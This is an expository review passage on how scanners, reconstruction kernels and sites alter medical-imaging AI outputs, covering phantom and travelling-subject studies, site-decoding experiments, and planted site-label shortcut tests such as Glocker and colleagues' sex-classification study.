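With ordinary hospital data, researchers can't easily measure how much a scanner alone changes a model's output, because hospitals scan different patients on different machines. Researchers can avoid this problem by imaging the same person or object in several ways. The disease is then the same in every image, so any change in the output must come from the machine, the settings or the ordinary variation between repeat scans. Repeating a scan on the same machine shows how large that variation is.

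### Phantoms and specimens

A phantom is an object made for test scans. It keeps still and radiation can't harm it, so researchers can scan it on as many CT machines as they like. In 2015, Mackin and colleagues used one to test *radiomics*, which predicts a diagnosis or outcome from many numbers, called features, that describe the brightness and texture of a region such as a tumour. They collected 17 scans of the phantom on machines from four manufacturers and compared the features with those from scans of 20 patients' lung tumours. For the same phantom material, some features varied about as much between scanners as they did between patients' tumours, so a prediction based on them could reflect the scanner as much as the tumour.

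Phantoms are only useful if their materials respond to the scanner as tissue does. In the brain phantom described earlier, the materials representing white and grey matter had nearly equal T1 values, so it would show little of the contrast change seen in a real brain between 1.5 T and 3 T.

Specimens avoid this problem because they are real tissue. In pathology, a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several scanners. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts* (2026) found that most of the pathology foundation models it examined, which are large networks pretrained on images of tissue, encoded pronounced differences between scanners. The AUC of predictions built on these networks remained largely stable, but their calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, shifted with the scanner. Measuring only AUC would not reveal this change, as in the earlier example of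 a uniform rise in scores.

### One CT scan, several kernels

CT allows an even stricter comparison. If a hospital keeps the raw projections, it can reconstruct one scan with both a soft and a sharp kernel. The patient's position, breathing and radiation dose are then identical, and only the kernel differs.

Camps (2023), in *Categorisation of CT Reconstruction Kernels*, measured noise in patient scans from two public lung collections. Kernels with more noise also tended to have finer-grained noise, with a rank correlation of 0.79, so changing the kernel usually alters both the amount and the texture of noise. The scans came from different patients, so this experiment did not hold anatomy constant.

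Noise matters for emphysema, a disease that destroys the walls of the lung's air sacs. The damaged lung holds more air and looks darker on CT, so a common measure of emphysema is the share of lung voxels below −950 HU. As an illustration, suppose that healthy lung averages −870 HU and that the noise follows a bell curve. The share of voxels below the threshold is then

```
share = Φ((−950 − (−870)) / SD) = Φ(−80 / SD)
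```

where SD is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table starts from an SD of 25 HU and applies the earlier rule relating noise to the number of photons.

| Change to the scan | SD of noise (HU) | Healthy lung below −950 HU |
|---|---|---|
| None (soft kernel) | 25 | 0.07% |
| A quarter of the dose | 50 | 5.5% |
| Slices a fifth as thick | 56 | 7.6% |
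| Sharper kernel | 60 | 9.1% |

The lung is healthy and has the same average brightness in every row. The sharper kernel alone makes about one voxel in eleven look emphysematous.

In a second hypothetical patient, emphysema has reduced a tenth of the lung to an average of −970 HU. With the soft kernel, 7.9% of this patient's voxels fall below −950 HU, which is less than the healthy patient's 9.1% with the sharp kernel. With the same kernel for both, the patient with emphysema correctly has the higher percentage, at 7.9% against 0.07% with the soft kernel and 14.5% against 9.1% with the sharp one. Real lungs are less uniform and the noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so the exact percentages would differ. The direction of the error is more dependable, because most healthy lung tissue is brighter than the threshold and extra noise therefore pushes more voxels below it.

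The error can affect an AI model in two ways. The model may classify noisy lung as diseased. Or its developers may have used the −950 HU measurement to label the training scans, so that the kernel changed the labels as well as the images. A network that learned to recognize the sharp kernel would then predict those labels better, even if every kernel had been used on the same mix of patients.

Nodule measurements are sensitive for a different reason. Volume grows with the cube of the diameter, so a change of kernel that moves the outline of a 6-millimetre nodule outward by 0.3 millimetres on each side raises its measured volume by 33%. Lung-screening programmes often treat a rise of 25% as growth. Slice thickness can have an even larger effect. The 2-millimetre nodule in the earlier example measured 0 HU on a thin slice and −510 HU on a thick one, so software that looks for tissue above −400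 HU would find it only on the thin slice.

Newer reconstruction can instead lower these measurements. If a hospital installs deep-learning reconstruction and the noise falls from 60 to 25 HU, the apparent emphysema in the healthy lung drops from 9.1% to 0.07%. Someone comparing scans from before and after the upgrade could mistake the drop for recovery.

Photon-counting CT, which entered clinical use in 2021, also changes the detector. A conventional detector adds up the energy of the X-rays that reach it, whereas a photon-counting one registers photons individually and sorts them by energy. This removes much of the electronic noise and permits smaller detector elements, which give finer detail. The software can also compute how the image would look at a single chosen X-ray energy. That choice changes the brightness of calcium and iodine much as tube voltage does, so plaques and vessels may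 look brighter or darker than in the conventional scans used to train a model.

### Calcium scores and risk categories

A small change in brightness can alter a clinical category when calcium in the arteries of the heart is scored. The standard measure, the *Agatston score*, multiplies the area of each plaque above 130 HU by a weight that depends on the plaque's brightest point. The weight is 1 for a peak of 130–199 HU, 2 for 200–299, 3 for 300–399 and 4 from 400 upwards. The patient's score is the sum over all plaques and slices.

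Suppose a patient has a single plaque of 60 square millimetres. If its peak is 195 HU on one scanner, the score is 60. If another scanner shows the peak at 205 HU, the score doubles to 120, and the patient crosses the commonly used boundary of 100.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Making data speak the same language*, a report from the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, quotes the radiologist Merel Huisman as saying that up to 7% of patients move to a different risk category depending on the vendor. The article doesn't name the study or the measurement behind this figure, which isn't an error rate for medical AI. It may come from a 2014 study by Willemink and colleagues, who scanned hearts from deceased human donors on CT machines from four vendors and estimated that the differences in calcium score could move up to 6.5% of people at intermediate risk into another category. If so, the figure is a maximum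 for one measurement, in one risk group, on scanners that are now more than a decade old.

### The same people on several scanners

MRI offers no equivalent of re-reconstructing one scan at another field strength, so researchers send people from scanner to scanner instead. The test of *CATNUS*, a model that outlines small structures within the thalamus, used scans of one healthy man of about 50 who visited 116 scanners in two and a half years. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* describes a broader collection called ON-Harmony. Its 20 healthy volunteers each visited six 3 T scanners, from a pool of eight made by Siemens, Philips and GE. Nine of them also had five extra scans on a single machine. With this design, researchers can split a measurement into four parts:

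```
measurement = person + scanner + (person × scanner) + repeat error
```

The scanner part is an offset that all participants share. It is fairly harmless, since it leaves the ranking of patients intact and a hospital can subtract it once it is known. The person × scanner part is how much a scanner's effect differs between participants. It changes the ranking, and no single correction for the whole scanner can remove it.

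Estimates of how much variance comes from the scanner differ with the measurement. *Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a travelling cohort* compared a 3 T Siemens scanner with a 3 T Philips scanner. Scanner effects accounted for 11.8% of the variance in functional connectivity, which describes how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, and 7.9% of the variance in structural connectivity, which describes the nerve-fibre pathways between regions. In an earlier study of functional connectivity on Siemens and GE machines at eight sites, the figure was only 2.5%. The newer study's scans also differed in head coils and sequence details, so its higher figure reflects the whole set-up and not just the manufacturer.

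For whole images, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, attributed 72.6% of the variance to the person scanned and 13.7% to the scanner hardware. A matching test in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) also supports the view that anatomy affects images more than the scanner does. Nine adults had scans on a GE machine at one site and a Siemens machine at another, and simple measures of image similarity matched scans of the same person with an AUC above 0.986.

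A 13.7% share can still cause trouble, because disease often accounts for little of the variance in an image. The more useful comparison is between the scanner effect and the disease effect. In 2019, Yamashita and colleagues made this comparison for functional brain MRI in psychiatric disorders. They combined ordinary multi-site data, in which each site had recruited its own participants, with scans of travelling subjects. The reasoning is simple to write down:

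```
site's own participants:  site average − overall average = equipment + recruitment
travelling subjects:      site average − overall average = equipment
```

Suppose a site's own participants average 0.10 higher than those at other sites on some measure of connectivity, and the travelling subjects average 0.06 higher at that site than elsewhere. The equipment then accounts for 0.06 of the difference and recruitment for the remaining 0.04. According to Rahbar's (2026) summary of the results in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, the equipment and recruitment differences were each about as large as the effects of the disorders. An uneven mix of patients across sites could therefore create or hide an effect as large as the one under study. Identical scanners at every site would have solved only part of the problem, because the recruitment differences would have remained.

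### Do AI outputs stay the same?

The studies above measured images and quantities computed from them. Others ran trained models on repeat scans. Many report an *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which in its consistency form is

```
ICC = person variance / (person variance + person × scanner variance + repeat-error variance)
```

An ICC of 1 means that the measured differences between people are the same on every scanner. This form of the ICC excludes any offset that a scanner adds to everyone's results, so it would not change if one scanner made everybody's brain look five years older.

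*Repeatability and reproducibility of brain age estimates in multiple sclerosis* used it to test three public models that estimate a person's age from a brain MRI. The gap between estimated and actual age is of interest because a brain that looks old for its age may have suffered damage. Patients with multiple sclerosis had two scans on each of three machines, a GE scanner and two Siemens models, the 1.5 T Sola and the 3 T Vida. On any one machine, estimates from the first and second scans agreed almost perfectly, with ICCs above 0.94 for all three models. Between machines, brainageR's ICCs stayed above 0.93. DeepBrainNet's ICC was 0.97 between the two Siemens scanners but only 0.63 and 0.61 between the GE scanner and each of them, so for this model the change of manufacturer mattered more than the change of field strength.

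If patients' true age gaps have a standard deviation of 8 years, an ICC of 0.62 implies a scanner-dependent error of about 6 years per patient. The two repeat scans on each machine rule out ordinary scan-to-scan variation as the cause. brainageR succeeded on the same images, which shows that the scanners had not destroyed the relevant information and that the size of the scanner effect depended on the model.

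Direct comparisons of measurements show offsets between scanners. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements* compared volumes from 1.5 T and 3 T scanners, using the same protocols and the FreeSurfer software. Whole-brain and cortical volumes agreed well. The volumes of some deep grey-matter structures and parts of the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's halves, differed systematically between scanners, even though the ranking of people was stable. A hospital that compares a patient's volumes with a fixed normal range could therefore reach different conclusions on the two machines, despite a high intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

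Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* (2019) tested AVRA, a model that rates the shrinkage of brain tissue, on people scanned twice on each of three scanners. Ratings barely changed between repeat scans on the same machine, and only the 3 T scanner's images led to notably different ratings for some patients. A version of AVRA trained on several datasets gave better ratings on new data overall than one trained only on ADNI, a research dataset, but for many people its ratings varied more between scanners. The ADNI version's more consistent ratings appeared to be systematically too low. A model that gave everyone the same rating would be perfectly stable, so a same-anatomy test should be combined with a test of accuracy.

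The most recent travelling-subject work concerns encoders, networks that turn a scan into a list of numbers, called features, for other models to use. In 2026, Navarro-González and colleagues tested several encoders on scans of the same 20 people from eight scanners. Luu and Tuchinov (2026) report in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* that encoders trained to predict anatomical information or age were robust to scanner differences, while self-supervised encoders, which learn from scans without such labels, were not. The encoders that were not robust included BrainIAC, which was made for brain MRI.

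BrainIAC's training method may explain this, because it rewards the network for giving similar features to two altered copies of the same scan and different features to other scans. Both copies carry the same scanner signature unless the alterations destroy it, so the signature can help the network tell scans apart. Training on age rewards this less, except where age and scanner are correlated in the training data. The comparison by Navarro-González and colleagues can't prove this explanation, because they used existing encoders that may also differ in other ways.

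Studies use few travelling subjects because each one needs many appointments. *Reliability of multi-site UK Biobank MRI brain phenotypes* used eight, seven women and one man, and acknowledges that one or two unusual results could have swayed its findings. Samples this small give imprecise estimates. If the differences between eight people's scores on two scanners are normally distributed and have a sample standard deviation of 1 unit, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 2.0. With 20 people, it still runs from about 0.8 to 1.5.

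The participants are also mostly young or healthy, since seriously ill people can't spend weeks travelling between scanners. The multiple sclerosis study is an exception. Even if results are stable in healthy volunteers, a scanner could still change how a tumour or a small stroke looks, and that may be the only part of the image that matters for the diagnosis.

### Simulated acquisition changes

Simulation experiments can include sick people because a computer alters existing scans. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, started with scans of 95 people with diffuse glioma, a type of brain tumour. Six Nigerian centres had taken four kinds of MRI of each person at 1.5 T. The researchers applied seven alterations at five settings each, which gave 13,300 altered volumes to compare with 380 originals.

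Three of the alterations change the image's spatial frequencies. One adds two strong spikes, which put stripes across the whole image, as electrical interference can. Another weakens every third line of frequencies and produces faint displaced copies of the head, called ghosts. The third discards high frequencies, which blurs the image and creates ripples, known as ringing, beside sharp edges. The other four work on the brightness I of each voxel, scaled from 0 to 1:

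```
blur:      average each voxel with its neighbours, using bell-curve weights
shading:   I × (1 − λ · r²)
noise:     √[(I + σ·ε₁)² + (σ·ε₂)²]
contrast:  I^γ
```

Here r² grows with distance from the centre of the volume and reaches 0.75 in the corners, while ε₁ and ε₂ are random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The noise formula imitates MRI, in which noise turns a black background grey. With σ from 0.07 to 0.15, a background of 0 rises to an average of about 0.09 to 0.19. The mildest shading, with λ at 0.6, dims the corners to 55% of their brightness, and the strongest turns them black. The researchers chose the settings by eye to range from subtle to pronounced, and did not match them to particular scanners.

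They then ran five encoders on the original and altered scans and compared the features with a measure called *centred kernel alignment* (CKA):

```
CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)
```

X holds the features of the original scans, with one row per patient, and Y holds those of the altered scans, both with their averages subtracted. The vertical bars denote the overall size of a matrix. CKA is 1 if the alteration preserves the pattern of similarities among patients and approaches 0 if that pattern is lost.

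| Encoder | Pretraining data | Features fairly stable under | Features most affected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes of many organs | Noise, blur, contrast, ghosts, ringing | Strong shading and spikes, but only gradually |
| NeuroVFM | 5.24 million MRI and CT volumes of the head | Blur, contrast, ghosts, ringing | Spikes |
| Neuro-SimCLR | 44,958 brain MRI scans | Ghosts, ringing | Noise, shading, spikes |
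| BrainFM | 7,800 real brain images | Mild alterations | Noise, shading, blur, ghosts, ringing, spikes |
| BrainIAC | 32,015 brain MRI scans | Very little | Most alterations, above all spikes, ghosts and ringing |

BrainIAC's poor result agrees with the travelling-subject study, so each finding is less likely to be an artifact of its study's method. The amount of pretraining data doesn't explain the ranking, since NeuroVFM had about 50 times as much as 3DINO and was less stable. The training method alone doesn't explain it either, because Neuro-SimCLR was trained by the same method as BrainIAC and withstood ghosting and ringing much better. The encoders also differ in design and image preparation, and Mielcarz and colleagues acknowledge that five encoders are too few to separate the effects of all these differences.

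Another limitation of CKA is that a high value does not rule out a shortcut. If an alteration adds the same amount to every patient's features, subtracting the averages removes it, so X equals Y and CKA is exactly 1. A classifier can still use that fixed shift to recognize a scanner. NeuroVFM had high CKA under several alterations, but in a two-dimensional map of its features, the altered scans still formed separate groups according to the alteration. Its features preserved the relations among patients but also contained information about how the images had been altered.

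Changes in features don't necessarily change the final result either. Mielcarz and colleagues ran the same images through TumorSynth, a separate model that outlines brain tissue and tumours, and compared its outlines before and after each alteration. Ghosts disrupted the outlines most, with the average Dice score between the two sets falling from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest. Spikes, which strongly affected four of the five encoders, had only a moderate effect. These scores measure agreement between two outputs of the same model, so they don't show whether either outline was correct.

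The simulations cover only some of the ways in which scanners differ. Spikes and ghosts are faults that a technologist would try to prevent, rather than normal differences between machines. The contrast formula changes all voxels of equal brightness in the same way, but a real change in repetition time or field strength alters each tissue's brightness according to its T1. An encoder could therefore pass all seven tests and still produce different outputs when the field strength changes from 1.5 T to 3 T.

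### From a shifted output to a wrong diagnosis

A same-anatomy experiment can measure how far a scanner moves a model's score. The effect on diagnosis also depends on which patients each scanner examines, which the experiment deliberately removes. Take a model with an AUC of 0.80 whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 in healthy and in diseased patients. Suppose a travelling-subject study finds that scanner A raises every score by 0.5 compared with scanner B. In a test set that mixes images from both scanners, the AUC would be:

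| Diseased patients on scanner A | Healthy patients on scanner A | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.79 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.73 |

The physical shift is the same in all three rows. It hardly affects the AUC if the scanners get a similar mix of patients, but it makes the model look better than it is if sicker patients go to scanner A.

This model's scores respond to the way scanner A renders tissue, but the model has not learned the link between scanner and disease. A model that had learned that link as a shortcut could show the same half-unit shift in travelling subjects, so their scans alone can't distinguish the two models.

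## Experiments that read the scanner from the image and tie it to the label

A model can use the scanner as a shortcut only if it can tell from the image which scanner was used and learns to link that scanner to the diagnosis. Researchers have tested these two steps separately. In *site decoding*, they train a classifier to identify the scanner or site an image came from. In a *planted-association experiment*, they select training images so that site and label are correlated, then measure how the model's results change.

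### Naming the scanner

Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020), in *Name that manufacturer*, collected 782 head CT scans from two Boston hospitals, half from GE machines and half from Siemens machines, with similar age and gender distributions in each half. They took three random slices from each scan, stacked them in random order and gave them to a small network with three convolutional blocks. Two groups of these networks identified the manufacturer with average accuracies of 98.1% and 98.9%, and neither group misclassified any Siemens scans as GE.

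Because CT brightness is calibrated, the networks probably relied on noise and texture, but Biondetti and colleagues did not establish which cue mattered. When a scan had no 5-millimetre slices, the team computed them from thinner ones. If one manufacturer's scans needed this more often, the networks could have identified the manufacturer from the resulting smoothness.

MRI scanners are just as easy to tell apart. In *A domain adaptation benchmark for T1-weighted brain magnetic resonance image segmentation*, Saat, Nogovitsyn and colleagues (2022) trained a simple network to identify the scanner vendor from 3 T scans of 180 people, 60 each from GE, Philips and Siemens machines. Its accuracy was 99.4%. Everyone was presumed healthy and each group was half women, so neither disease nor sex could have helped much. However, the GE scans used a different sequence from the other two, so the vendor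 label also reflected a difference in protocol.

For chest X-rays, researchers have mostly trained models to identify the source dataset, which reflects the combined effects of the hospital, its machines, its patients and any processing before release. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, sampled 100,000 frontal X-rays from each of four public collections, three American and one Spanish. They standardized the images' size, file format and compression setting, cropped them to the lungs, and covered the top corners with black patches to hide markers. A ResNet50 network still identified the collection with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

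Dack and Dai then removed more and more of the image. With everything blacked out except the heart, lungs and adjacent large vessels, accuracy was 99.0%. It was 86.6% when they replaced the X-ray with a map of 14 anatomical structures, which keeps none of the original's noise, contrast or brightness, and 88.6% when they used only one-pixel-wide outlines of those structures. The collections must therefore differ in geometry as well as appearance. Patients' ages, body sizes and positions could all contribute. The software that drew the maps may also have made different mistakes on different hospitals' images, in which case the scanner could have influenced even the outlines.

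*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) also reports a classifier that identified almost perfectly which of the same four collections an X-ray came from, using only X-rays taken from back to front. In the same study, disease models performed substantially worse when moved from one collection to another. Both findings are consistent with large differences between the collections, but they don't establish that the disease models relied on the cues that identify a collection.

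### Is it the scanner or the people?

A site classifier can succeed by recognizing a site's patients rather than its scanner. In *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020) compared these two kinds of information. They pooled 35,320 brain MRI scans from 17 studies and reduced each scan to 55 volumes and 70 measures of cortical thickness. They then trained a classifier on these measurements from healthy participants, after cutting the two largest studies down to a more typical size. It identified the correct study 71.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for guessing, or 7.8% after allowing for the studies' unequal sizes.

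A second classifier, given only each person's age and sex, reached 37.9%, because many of the studies recruited from particular age groups. The classifier that used brain measurements often mixed up studies of children and adolescents, as one based on age would. It almost never confused the single-scanner HCP with any other study. Age and sex explain part of the 71.5%. The rest could come from scanners, other traits of the participants, or both.

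*Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (Souza, Wilms and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset assembled for detecting Parkinson's disease. It contains 1,880 T1-weighted brain scans from 41 sites, 46% of them from people with the disease. After the usual preparation, which included removing the skull and aligning the brains, a network identified the site correctly for 85% of test scans. Accuracy was still 85% after the researchers applied *histogram matching*, which changes the brightness values in each scan so that their distribution resembles that of a reference scan.

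They then discarded brightness altogether and used deformation maps. Alignment software stretches some regions of a person's brain image and compresses others to fit a standard template, and a deformation map records the logarithm of the volume change at each voxel. A value of 0 means no change, and the sign distinguishes expansion from shrinkage. A network given only these maps still identified the correct site for 54% of the scans. Real differences in anatomy could explain this, as could geometric distortion from an uneven magnetic field or alignment errors that vary with image quality.

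From the deformation maps, the network correctly identified the site for 74% of healthy participants but only 32% of Parkinson's patients. This gap may be due more to which sites supplied the healthy participants than to the disease. In separate statistical tests, Souza and colleagues found that both disease status and scanner type contributed to the networks' success.

As a check, Souza and colleagues shuffled all the scans into ten artificial sites of 188 scans each. The networks then scored about 10%, the level expected from guessing, which shows that the networks needed real differences between sites to succeed. The original task had a different chance level because it had 41 sites of unequal size. Souza and colleagues believe that a disease classifier could use the same features as shortcuts, but they say they did not show one doing so.

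### Was the information there before training?

The usual way to examine a large pretrained network is to freeze its weights and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its output features. Rahbar tested whether a probe's ability to identify the site shows that the network learned about scanners during pretraining. The test used data from 546 people at six sites in ABIDE-I, a public collection of brain scans from autism research.

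Rahbar needed a score that could be compared between tasks with different numbers of possible answers. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each category, averaged over the categories, so a large site counts no more than a small one. The chance-corrected score is

```
score = max(0, (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K))
```

where K is the number of categories. Guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. A balanced accuracy of 50% scores 0.40 when there are six sites but 0 when there are two sexes, because half right is all that guessing would achieve with two options. For six sites, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 96%.

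Three encoders had the same architecture, SwinUNETR, and differed only in their weights. One had been pretrained on about 41,000 brain MRI scans and another on CT scans. The third had random weights and no training at all. At the deepest stage, whose features researchers reuse most often, the site scores were:

| Encoder | ABIDE-I, six sites | ABIDE-II, six other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain MRI | 0.95 | 0.87 |
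| Pretrained on CT | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Untrained | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The untrained encoder did at least as well as the pretrained ones. Untrained networks of two other designs averaged 0.92 and 0.99 on a smaller sample from ABIDE-I. By comparison, the best score for sex, age or autism diagnosis from any of the SwinUNETR encoders at any depth on ABIDE-I was 0.41. (For age, Rahbar used the share of variation explained.)

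A probe can learn to tell two sites' scans apart even from the outputs of random filters. A random filter combines neighbouring voxels into a number that depends on their brightness and contrast, so if the sites' scans differ in brightness and contrast, the filter's outputs usually differ too. The probe only has to learn that difference from examples.

In the other control, Rahbar removed the encoder, shrank each scan to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, and trained probes directly on those 1,728 values. They scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex, and explained 7% of the variation in age. Each voxel is nearly 14 millimetres wide, so most of the fine noise and sharpness must have averaged out. Broad differences remain, such as shading, the balance of bright and dark regions, and the size and position of the head in the frame, because Rahbar had kept the skull and had not corrected shading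 or aligned the heads.

The two controls show that the raw scans contain site information and that even a random network preserves it. Pretraining on cleaner data therefore wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, though it might have been if only the pretrained encoders had revealed the site. Developers would have to change the scans before they enter the encoder or remove site information from the encoder's features.

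Rahbar also tested whether differences among the people scanned could explain the scores, by subtracting the effects of age, sex and autism diagnosis from the features. The score for the brain-pretrained encoder stayed at 0.94, the CT-pretrained one fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and the untrained one fell from 0.98 to 0.93. These scores come from a single split of the data into training and test sets, and the choice of split can change a site score by 0.03 to 0.05, so the changes are close to noise. Age, sex and diagnosis explain little of the site information. Unrecorded traits, such as head movement, could explain more, but ABIDE has no travelling subjects to test this.

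Functional MRI gave a similar but weaker result. Rahbar's probe scored 0.81 for site and explained 51% of the variation in age using measures of functional connectivity. After the data had passed through five layers of random weights, the probe still scored 0.36 for site but could no longer predict age.

### Why a failed site classifier proves little

Researchers also use site decoding to judge harmonization. If a classifier can no longer identify the site after an adjustment, they take this as a sign that it worked. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this test as widely adopted and warns that low accuracy can also result from removing real biology. Wachinger and colleagues saw this happen when they rescaled each brain volume to have the same average and spread at every site. Accuracy in identifying the study fell from 69% to 43%, but the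 volumes also lost almost all of their correlation with age.

A site classifier can score low even when the scans still contain site information. Islam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, used single slices from 1,112 people at 17 ABIDE sites. They trained a classifier on unaltered scans, where it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.95, and then applied it unchanged to altered ones. A simple blur reduced its accuracy to 0.07, about the same as guessing. The blur did not harmonize the scans, and it moved their brightness values further from those of the site that the other methods used as a target. The blurred images were unlike any in the classifier's training data, and it assigned almost all of them to Yale.

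Researchers have to train a new classifier on the altered images to find out what information remains. Islam and colleagues did this for HACA3, a harmonization method that makes scans look as if they came from a chosen site. The original classifier scored 0.25 on HACA3's output, while a newly trained one scored 0.75 and one trained only on the distribution of brightness values scored 0.71. The original classifier's accuracy also depended on chance in training. When the researchers repeated its training from five random starting points, its accuracy on images from another method, CycleGAN, ranged from 0.13 to 0.59.

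The same experiments help explain why Rahbar's tiny images were so informative. Islam and colleagues' classifiers identified the site from the outline of the head alone with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.22 from age, sex and diagnosis together. Anatomy could explain some of this, but sites also differed in voxel size and in how the scan framed the head. The study covers one collection, with 90 people in the main test, and most of the harmonization methods were the researchers' own untuned versions, so it provides little evidence about which method is best. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that site information can remain in the images even when a classifier fails to identify the site.

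If a classifier can identify the scanner or site from an image, the image contains that information, but a disease model may not use it. When every site has the same proportion of patients with the disease, recognizing the site does little to help a model predict disease.

### Planting a link between site and label

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, selected 296 people from each of two British studies of presumably healthy people, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, and matched the two groups for age and sex. Both studies used 3 T Siemens scanners, 32-channel head coils, the same type of sequence and 1-millimetre voxels. The scanner models and some timings differed, but the two datasets were still nearly as similar as pooled data get.

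The researchers removed the skull, corrected the shading, aligned the brains with a template and rescaled the brightness. They used either *rigid* alignment, which only shifts and rotates a brain, or *affine* alignment, which also stretches it to the template's overall size and proportions. A random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, then identified which study each scan came from with 96.96% accuracy after rigid alignment and 98.82% after affine alignment. Its accuracy on maps of grey matter was between 80% and 97%, depending on the software and alignment.

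Next, they trained random forests to predict each person's sex, a useful stand-in for disease because the label is reliable and doesn't depend on the scanner. They changed only which people they took from which study:

| Data for training and testing | Accuracy, rigid | Accuracy, affine |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, sexes balanced in each | 82.60% | 79.73% |
| Both studies, sexes split 80/20 in one and 20/80 in the other | 85.87% | 84.78% |
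| All women from Cam-CAN, all men from UK Biobank | 94.59% | 98.99% |
| Cam-CAN only | 81.42% | 77.70% |
| UK Biobank only | 84.46% | 81.08% |
| Train on Cam-CAN, test on UK Biobank | 81.42% | 73.65% |
| Train on UK Biobank, test on Cam-CAN | 78.04% | 62.16% |

When the sexes were balanced, accuracy on the pooled data was similar to accuracy within each study. When every woman came from Cam-CAN and every man from UK Biobank, accuracy rose to 98.99% with affine alignment, or about 3 errors among 296 people. A model could have scored about as well by identifying the study alone, without using any sex differences in the brain, since the study classifier had scored 98.82%.

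Affine alignment strengthened the effect of the planted link. Men's brains are larger on average, and alignment removes much of this evidence of sex by stretching every brain to one size. Accuracy on the balanced data therefore fell slightly, from 82.60% to 79.73%, while accuracy with the sexes fully separated rose from 94.59% to 98.99%. Alignment also made the study slightly easier to identify from an image, possibly because interpolation leaves different traces in different images. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of weakening the real evidence of sex.

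The 80/20 arrangement, the same split as in the earlier example of machines A and B, is more like the links found in hospitals. If the evidence of sex in the images follows bell curves of equal width and gives 79.73% accuracy by itself, a model that combined it perfectly with the identity of the study would reach about 86%. The measured 84.78% is close to that limit. The 86% would be an average of 95% accuracy for people who fit the pattern and only 50% for those who don't, such as a man in the mostly female group. The measured rise of five points is less certain than the effect of full separation, because with a few hundred people each figure could be off by 3 or 4 points.

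The last two rows of the table measure loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data, not a shortcut, because a model trained on one study can't learn a link between study and sex. Differences between the participants that remained after matching on age and sex could also contribute to the loss. With affine alignment, the model trained on UK Biobank scored 81.08% on UK Biobank and 62.16% on Cam-CAN. Its average confidence rose from 63% to 68%, so a user who watched only the confidence would have seen no warning. The model trained on Cam-CAN lost less accuracy when tested on UK Biobank, and Glocker and colleagues don't explain the difference.

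Glocker and colleagues did not test the model trained on women from Cam-CAN and men from UK Biobank on men from Cam-CAN or women from UK Biobank, where the shortcut would give the wrong answer. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues ran that kind of test with pneumonia, and their models misclassified almost all of the people who did not fit the training pattern. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) deliberately linked disease to source by taking pneumonia cases mostly from one American collection and healthy cases mostly from another. The researchers converted every image to the same file format, because otherwise a model might have learned the format instead of the disease or the source.

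### Planting the lesions instead

Biondetti and colleagues controlled the disease by using software to place an artificial sphere in the brain on half of their CT scans, then trained networks to identify those scans. In the easy task, all the spheres had a radius of 21 to 26 millimetres and a brightness of about 50 HU. In the medium task, 20% of the spheres were smaller, at 13 to 17 millimetres, and fainter, at about 40 HU, which is close to normal brain tissue. In the hard task, 35% were such spheres.

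Each manufacturer had spheres in half of its scans, so knowing the manufacturer didn't help to predict the label. The software also added the spheres after reconstruction, which means that the scanner had not affected how they looked. Any difference between manufacturers therefore had to come from the surrounding image. The AUCs below are averages over six selected networks:

| Training scans | Test scans | Easy | Medium | Hard |
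|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | GE | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| GE | Siemens | 0.919 | 0.826 | 0.784 |
| Siemens | GE | 0.975 | 0.890 | 0.717 |
| Siemens | Siemens | 0.969 | 0.844 | 0.772 |
| Both | GE | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.801 |
| Both | Siemens | 0.992 | 0.858 | 0.758 |

The performance of the networks trained on GE scans dropped more on Siemens scans as the task became harder, by 0.068 in the easy task and 0.173 in the hard one. Most of their errors were false alarms. In the hard task, they flagged 89% of the Siemens scans that had a sphere, but also 54% of those that had none. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would not have improved how the networks ranked the scans, which had also worsened, as the lower AUC showed.

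The networks trained on Siemens scans don't fit this explanation. In the medium task, they did better on GE scans than on Siemens scans. In the hard task, they did somewhat better on Siemens scans but poorly on both. The results for networks trained on scans from both manufacturers are also puzzling. These networks had twice as many training scans as the GE-only networks, yet in the hard task they did worse on GE scans and even slightly worse on Siemens scans.

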